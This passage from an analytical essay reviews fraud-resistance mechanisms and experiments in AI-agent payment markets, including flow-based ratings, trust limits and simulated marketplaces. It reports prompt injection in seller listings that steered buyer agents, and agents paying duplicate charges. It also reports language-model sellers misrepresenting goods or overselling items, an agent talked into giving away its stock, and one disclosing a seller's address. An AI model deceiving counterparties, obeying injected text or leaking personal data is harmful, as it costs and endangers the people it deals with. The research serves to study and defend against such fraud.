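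In this case, each dollar of stake reduces the gain from cheating by a dollar and the value of honesty by 30 cents. If tying up money cost much more, a larger stake could reduce the value of honesty by more than it reduces the gain from cheating. Gatta and colleagues show that in the simplest version of their model this would never turn an honest agent into a cheat, as long as the agent earns more in fees than the stake costs it. They did not analyse stakes above that limit. They also found that a larger stake gives honest agents less reason to spend money on quality, because each customer becomes less profitable.

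A market should therefore require the smallest stake that still deters cheating. It also needs a reliable way to decide who has cheated. ERC-8004's validation registry could help with that once it is running.

### Ratings based on a buyer's own suppliers

Ramji and colleagues designed Anduin, a system that uses payments instead of ratings. They did the work at Circle, which would benefit if buyers felt safer spending its coin.

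They argue that ratings are too scarce to rely on, and cite Xiong and colleagues for a figure of fewer than 4,000. But the ratings in that study total 155,300, from 3,767 reviewers, so the lower figure is probably the number of reviewers. The better argument for using payments is that many of the ratings come from linked wallets and lack evidence of a purchase.

A seller can inflate its payment count by paying itself, so Anduin counts a payment to an unfamiliar seller only if the payer has also bought from one of the buyer's existing suppliers.

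Suppose a buyer has paid a data supplier $4. Two of the supplier's other customers have also tried a new seller. One paid the supplier and the new seller $8 each, and the other paid them $1 each. Each payment is like a pipe that can carry up to the amount paid. The new seller's rating is the maximum flow, the most that could run from the buyer through the supplier and its customers to the new seller. The other customers' pipes could carry $9 in total, but the pipe from the buyer to the supplier can carry only $4, so the rating is 4.

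A fraudster's fake customers add nothing to this flow if they pay only the fraudster. To add $3, they must also pay the buyer's supplier $3, which the fraudster does not get back. Splitting the $3 among 1,000 fake customers makes no difference. If the buyer's suppliers are honest, a fraudster with no genuine customers cannot get a rating higher than the amount it has paid those suppliers.

However, plain maximum flow is a poor way to rank sellers because many of them reach the same limit, which produced ties for 78% of the buyers in the test. Ramji and colleagues therefore tried two looser versions.

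| Version | How it treats the buyer's $4 | New seller's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Plain maximum flow | Both customers share the $4 | 4 |
| Summed flow | Each customer gets a separate limit of $4 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Amplified flow | The two limits form a shared pool of $8 | 8 |

The researchers collected 66 million x402 payments, worth $6.1 million, from 16 blockchains between March and August 2026. To test the ratings, they used payments up to 21 June to predict which new seller each buyer would try in the next 30 days. They could test only 813 of 136,646 buyers, mainly because fewer than 3% bought anything in those 30 days. A system that relies on a buyer's past payments is of little use to the many buyers who never return.

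With the payment weights used to measure attack costs, 22.8% of buyers went on to choose the seller that amplified flow ranked first. The figure was 23.2% for collaborative filtering, which counts how many customers of the buyer's suppliers have paid a seller, and 4.8% for plain maximum flow. Amplified flow's main advantage is that it costs more to manipulate.

| Fraudster's goal | Collaborative filtering | Plain maximum flow | Amplified flow |
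|---|---|---|---|
| Rank first for all 813 buyers | $358 (0.9%) | $4,673 (11.3%) | $8,259 (20%) |
| Rank in the top 25 for all 813 buyers | $50 (0.1%) | $898 (2.2%) | $554 (1.3%) |
| Rank first for the biggest spender | $1.86 (0.01%) | $289 (2.3%) | $291 (2.3%) |

The percentages are the cost divided by what the targeted buyers spent over 90 days, which was $41,331 for all 813 buyers and $12,612 for the biggest spender. The 20% figure applies to an attack on every buyer at once. A fraudster who targets only the biggest spender recovers the cost by capturing 2.3% of that buyer's spending. The true cost may be lower, because the fraudster receives real services for the money and may be able to use or resell them.

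The test also measures buyers' choice of seller, not their satisfaction. A payment raises a seller's rating whether the seller is honest or fraudulent. If a fraudster deceives one genuine customer, that customer's payment can help the fraudster attract others.

### If a known supplier is dishonest

Anduin's protection depends on the fraudster not controlling any of the buyer's existing suppliers. That is a strong assumption in a market where the median payment is one cent, because a fraudster could become a known supplier by selling a cheap, genuine service, then use that supplier to promote a second identity.

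Suppose a buyer has paid such a supplier 10 cents. The fraudster creates 1,000 fake customers, each of whom pays 10 cents to the supplier and 10 cents to the second identity. The fraudster gets all of this money back but pays $34 in fees for the 2,000 payments, at the average fee of 1.7 cents that Ramji and colleagues used. Summed and amplified flow, the versions that rank sellers well, would both give the second identity a rating of $100, because their limits grow with the number of customers. Plain maximum flow would still limit it to 10 cents.

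Newcomers are at a disadvantage even if everyone is honest. A buyer with no past payments gets no recommendations, so Ramji and colleagues suggest starting with a list of approved sellers. A new seller has no rating until a customer of one of the buyer's suppliers tries it. In the test, about 9% of buyers went on to choose a seller who was not on their list of candidates. Friedman and Resnick's newcomers had to accept worse terms until they had a record, but a new seller here may never appear on a buyer's list of candidates.

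### Limiting how much a buyer can lose

AgentValve, the system designed by Zhang and colleagues, limits how much money buyers can have at risk. Each agent extends a fixed amount of trust, measured in money, to certain other agents. A payment goes through only if a chain of agents with enough unused trust connects the buyer to the seller. The payment uses up that trust until the buyer reports on the service. A good report restores the used trust and creates direct trust between the buyer and the seller, while a bad report removes the used trust permanently.

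If honest agents extend a total of $20 of trust to a group of fraudsters, they can have at most $20 at risk with the group at any moment. Adding fake identities does not raise this limit. In simulations with up to 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk stayed the same, but it rose in proportion to the number of fake identities under systems based on total ratings or total payments.

The limit does not cover total losses over time. If a buyer fails to notice a fraud before the reporting deadline, the system restores the trust and the fraudster can steal again. A seller can also earn more trust through small honest sales before cheating on a large one, as in Gatta and colleagues' model.

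New sellers can pay a non-refundable fee to receive an equal amount of trust from an agent that the system's founders have chosen as trustworthy. A fraudster who pays $5, steals $5 and gets a bad report only breaks even. The fee discourages disposable identities, but honest newcomers have to pay it too, and everyone has to accept the founders' choice of trusted agents.

AgentValve can also block honest payments. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network of 1,055 participants from real Ethereum transactions and sampled 100 possible payments. Even with the loosest limits they tested, only half could go through. In larger and denser simulated networks, nearly all payments could. Processing a common payment costs about 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum, which is too much for a one-cent purchase. The price would be lower on Base, where a rating costs about a twentieth as much as on Ethereum.

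### Coin issuers and payment processors as chokepoints

Most x402 payments use USDC, so its issuer, Circle, may seem to be in the same position as the few banks that processed payments for spam-advertised goods. Investigators would also trace sellers more easily, because a test purchase could cost a cent instead of tens of dollars and the blockchain would show the seller's address at once.

But a seller can replace a wallet much faster than a merchant account. If Circle froze one address, the seller could create another within seconds and continue to accept USDC. The seller would lose the coins in the frozen wallet, which might be very little if it moved its income often, whereas the spammers' banks could withhold 10% of revenue for months. Circle would have comparable power only if sellers needed its approval, or had to leave a deposit, before receiving USDC, and then the market would no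 longer be open to everyone.

Facilitators could refuse to process payments to suspected fraudsters. Whether that would work depends on how many facilitators there are and how easily a seller could switch or run its own. Ramji and colleagues recorded which facilitator submitted each payment but did not report each one's share, which would show whether a few companies handle most of the market. Facilitators may have less reason than banks to check sellers. A merchant bank had to cover refunds when a seller disappeared, but nothing in the x402 process makes a facilitator do so.

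Escrow services are better placed to stop fraud because they hold the money before the seller receives it. Xiong and colleagues traced 669 ratings on Base that included an x402 payment reference, and 668 of the payments had gone through a single escrow contract. The contract pays the seller when a job succeeds and refunds the buyer when it fails or expires. A seller who lost access to the contract would have to find buyers willing to pay in advance without escrow.

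## Fraud in simulated agent markets

Blockchain records can show that reviewers share a source of funds, but not which of them are cheating. In a simulation, experimenters know which agents are cheating and can rerun the same market with one rule changed. Three such experiments examined how AI buyers choose between sellers, whether they can avoid a seller using many names, and which market rules protect honest traders.

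### The advantage of replying first

In Magentic Marketplace, the Microsoft simulation by Bansal and colleagues, each customer's agent looks for a business that sells one to three particular items and has one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The customer's benefit is

V·f − p

where p is the price, V is what the order is worth to the customer, and f is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. V is twice the average price of the items. If they usually cost $20, a restaurant that meets every requirement for $18 gives a benefit of $22, while one without the outdoor seating gives −$18.

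The markets had either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the researchers ran each experiment five times. When agents saw only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit. Longer lists of results made the agents' choices worse. In the larger restaurant market, showing 100 results instead of three reduced total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

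Most agents contacted only a few businesses and tended to accept the first offer. They chose the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times. The smallest gap they found was for GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, which chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5.

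The paper describes this as an advantage for speed over quality, but the ratio alone does not measure how much quality customers gave up. In a related test of list order, the three businesses were identical. If the offers were equally good here too, customers lost nothing by taking the first one. Taking the first offer is more dangerous in a market with dishonest sellers, because a seller who never intends to deliver can make an offer sooner, without checking stock or working out a price.

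### Dishonest descriptions

Bansal and colleagues also gave some businesses dishonest descriptions and counted how many of three possible payments those businesses received. Three of the five tactics used in the descriptions also work on people: false awards, invented reviews and warnings about rivals. The other two were a mild and a strong form of prompt injection, which is text written to look like instructions to the agent.

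| Buyer's model | False awards, invented reviews, warnings about rivals | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | The strong form won 1.6 of 3 payments in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | Some extra payments | Often won every payment |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Extra payments, especially for false awards and invented reviews | Often won every payment |

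A fraudster can add a false award to a description for free and keep rewriting the description until it works. As with a shared spam filter, this is most worthwhile against a model that shops for millions of customers, because a description that deceives it once may do so again in many other purchases.

### One seller with many names

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market with 12 sellers and 12 buyers over 50 rounds. In each round, a buyer saw up to five listings with the sellers' ratings and could buy at most one car. One dishonest operator, run by Gemini 3 Flash, controlled up to nine of the 12 sellers. It sold only cars in poor condition, worth $5,000 each, but described them as being in better condition. A car in mint condition typically cost at least $42,500. The operator wrote each seller's listings in a different style so that they would not look related.

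A seller's rating was the share of its last ten votes that were positive. New identities started with a rating of 0.8, and the operator replaced an identity once its rating fell below 0.3.

The buyers, run by Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, avoided most of the fraud. When the operator controlled three sellers, it took less than 5% of the market's revenue. When it controlled nine, three-quarters of all sellers, it took only 10% to 17%. But purchases fell from about ten a round to six. The drop may have come partly from buyers' caution and partly from there being only three honest sellers left.

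The replacement rule probably made the fraud easier to avoid. Honest sellers had nearly perfect ratings, while the fake ones averaged 0.4 to 0.5 because the operator kept using them long after buyers started complaining. A real fraudster with free identities could replace each one after its first few bad votes and nearly always show buyers a rating close to 0.8.

Karten and colleagues tried two ways of making buyers more resistant. The first was to instruct them to compare each price with the claimed condition and to consider the seller's rating and their own past purchases. When the operator controlled six sellers, these instructions cut the operator's share of revenue by about 30% without much reducing trade. Buyers, who had been losing a lot of money on average, almost broke even.

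The second was to train a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, by rewarding it for avoiding fraud and making good purchases. Its detection rate rose from 88% to 92%. That would mean a third fewer missed frauds, but the rate varied between 87% and 95% during training, so the gain may be partly chance. The trained model also ranked first of 20 on the researchers' overall score, but this is weak evidence that it resists fraud. The score also covers profits, bankruptcies and price stability, and the training helped much more in a separate experiment on price wars.

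### Rules that limit cheating

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) changed the rules of the market rather than improving the buyers. Over 200 rounds, 18 agents, all run by DeepSeek-V3, bartered three goods. Each agent could make only one of the goods, losing one point per unit made, and gained three points for each unit it consumed of the other two. An agent that accepted a trade could take the other side's goods and send nothing back. In three stages, the researchers added 16 simple programs designed to cheat, bringing the number of traders to 34.

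| Rule | How it works | Points per honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | If both traders agree, a neutral party carries out the exchange | 1,556 |
| Changing partners | Agents can drop trading partners and ask for new ones | 1,352 |
| Regulator | A program warns, fines and suspends suspicious agents | 1,288 |
| No formal rule | Agents can only send messages | 1,209 |
| Contracts | An agent that breaks a signed contract pays a penalty | 1,130 |
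| Public reputation | Everyone can see a score for each agent | 1,105 |
| Complaints | Victims pay a fee to have a case judged | 852 |
| Private punishment | Agents can spend their own points to punish others | 685 |

Mediation did best because it was free and made cheating impossible in any trade that both sides handed to the mediator. Contracts also protected victims, but agents often refused to sign them or let them expire. Agents completed 2,717 trades under contracts, compared with 12,563 with no formal rule.

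Public reputation did slightly worse than no rule. Agents could already remember how each partner had treated them and warn others by message, so a public score may have added little. But Ng and Shen ran each market only once, so small differences between the rules may be due to chance.

Ng and Shen then tried to defeat mediation by replacing the programmed cheats with DeepSeek-V3 agents told to do harm, and rewrote the instructions several times. The most damaging agents spread suspicions that honest traders couldn't check and distracted them with offers made in bad faith. Honest agents' points fell to 1,350, down 13.3% from their level with the programmed cheats. Ng and Shen did not run a market without cheats for the full 200 rounds, so the loss compared with such a market could be larger or smaller than 13.3%.

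The 13.3% figure is also uncertain because it comes from a single run. An earlier version of the hostile agents raised honest agents' points by 14%, perhaps by increasing trade. The improved hostile agents operated only in markets with mediation, so the experiment does not show how much damage they would do under the other rules.

The mediator here resembles the escrow services in blockchain markets, but it only had to move a known number of identical goods. An escrow service for AI agents has the harder job of deciding whether a report or a piece of code is good enough.

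### Whether newer models do better

Many of the models in these experiments are now old, and later tests suggest that some weaknesses have faded more than others. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between hotels and showed each choice in both orders. Five small or older models picked the first hotel at least 88% of the time, whatever it offered. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, responded to the hotels' features, though some still favoured one position.

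That test does not show whether the first-offer bias has gone, because Kireyev's models saw all the hotels at once, whereas the agents in Magentic Marketplace had to decide whether to wait for another offer. Bansal and colleagues had already found that their strongest models mostly ignored list order but still favoured early offers. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer in a market also influenced the opening offers of agents on the other side, even though those agents were free to ignore it.

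Training may reduce the bias. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller's agent that pursued the buyer with the highest opening bid, $10.50, and never learned that another buyer could pay up to $40.11. After training, the agent tested all three buyers before choosing one.

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026), the most recent evidence on dishonest sellers, tested 12 models on 80 payment tasks. The sellers were simulated, but the agents paid them in real USDC through x402. The best three models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, each failed one task. Nine of the 12 models fell for at least one trap. When a seller asked an agent to pay again for data it had already bought, the agent paid in 52 of 108 cases.

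Resistance to fraud varied widely even among models from the same company. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay twice, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed to all nine. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 tasks built mainly around dishonest sellers, while GPT-6 Luna passed two. A fraudulent seller would therefore earn most from customers with weaker agents, and might be able to identify them by trying a small trap first.

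Ordinary software could prevent much of this by checking receipts and price lists, since 112 of the 141 scams were repeat charges or prices above the seller's own list. Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, which runs the service that connected the agents to the models. They ran each task only once per model. A result of 79 passes out of 80 is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 7%.

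### Fraud that looks like a completed sale

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated second-hand market to measure frauds that a platform's own records would miss. Each market had 100 agents and ran for 30 days. The researchers then copied it, put 20 of the agents under the control of one of five models, and ran the copies for another week with different instructions. Because every copy started with the same goods and trading histories, the researchers could compare the effects of the instructions directly.

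With ordinary instructions, the platform recorded a completed sale in 15.4% of the tested sellers' deals even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised. Much of this happened because agents promised one item to several buyers, which all five models did without being told to cheat. When agents were instructed to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33.4%. It rose from 13.9% to 55.5% with GPT-5.4, but only from 13.1% to 16.2% with the newer GPT-5.5.

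The platform recorded 86% of deals as completed under ordinary instructions and 83% under dishonest ones. An operator who tracked only the completion rate would have missed most of the increase in fraud.

Cheating raised the average agent's weekly earnings from $20 to $33. Wang and colleagues then recalculated the results as if buyers had rejected every bad item they inspected before confirming a sale. Average earnings fell to $17.65 with ordinary instructions and $18.18 with dishonest ones, so inspection removed about 96% of the gain from cheating. In the profit condition, inspection reduced the share of attempts that ended in payment, and nobody had to identify the cheats. The calculation assumes that inspection always reveals the problem, which is more realistic for a missing tablet than for a malicious skill.

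### Trials with real goods

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings without checking back with them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods, according to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In parallel markets that did not lead to real exchanges, the company gave some people a weaker model. The median price was $12, and the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less when buying.

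People did not seem to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of deals at 4.05 out of 7 with the stronger model and 4.06 with the weaker one, where 4 meant fair to both sides. This is a problem for any market that relies on ratings, because a customer who doesn't realise their agent got a bad deal has no reason to leave a bad review. The trial provides little evidence about fraud, since the traders were colleagues who would meet to hand over the goods, and Anthropic did not try to make the market adversarial.

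People can also pressure an agent in ways that a simulation with only AI traders leaves out. Journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* persuaded an agent running their newsroom shop to give away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The harm may also go beyond money. *Meta AI Shares Seller’s Address* (Kinchlow, 2026) describes how Meta's Muse agent gave out a Facebook Marketplace seller's address and arranged a sale, and the buyer turned up unexpectedly at the seller's home.

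### What the experimenters decide in advance

Simulations are good at measuring how buyers respond to a particular trick, which is r in the profit condition, and how a new rule changes that response. But the experimenters usually choose the number of cheaters and the cost of cheating. In Agent Bazaar, Karten and colleagues let the operator have up to nine identities. In a real market, an operator would keep adding identities as long as each one earned more than it cost. The operator's 10% to 17% share of revenue is therefore not a forecast of how much fraud a real market would have.

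Simulated cheats also don't risk losing withheld income, as the counterfeit-software sellers did, or being arrested, as 3ve's operators did. A simulation without these penalties may overstate how attractive fraud is.

Short experiments may also understate the danger because real fraudsters have years to adapt. Bansal and colleagues note that their agents did not learn from earlier rounds, and Karten and colleagues trained their buyer against opponents that never changed. Spam filters looked very accurate until spammers began choosing words to get past them.

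Researchers can check a simulation by seeing whether it reproduces the results of experiments with people. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o sellers misrepresented their goods when only ratings restrained them, and did so less when they could lose a deposit for lying. An earlier experiment with human buyers had found the same. Because the sellers were language models in both experiments, the agreement supports using AI in place of human buyers but not in place of human fraudsters.

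In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices sent agents to trade real books based on the employees' real preferences. The company then reran each market dozens of times with other models and instructions. The choice of model affected negotiation results more than the instructions did. A similar trial that paid some participants to cheat and let them keep their gains would show how people adapt when the money is real.
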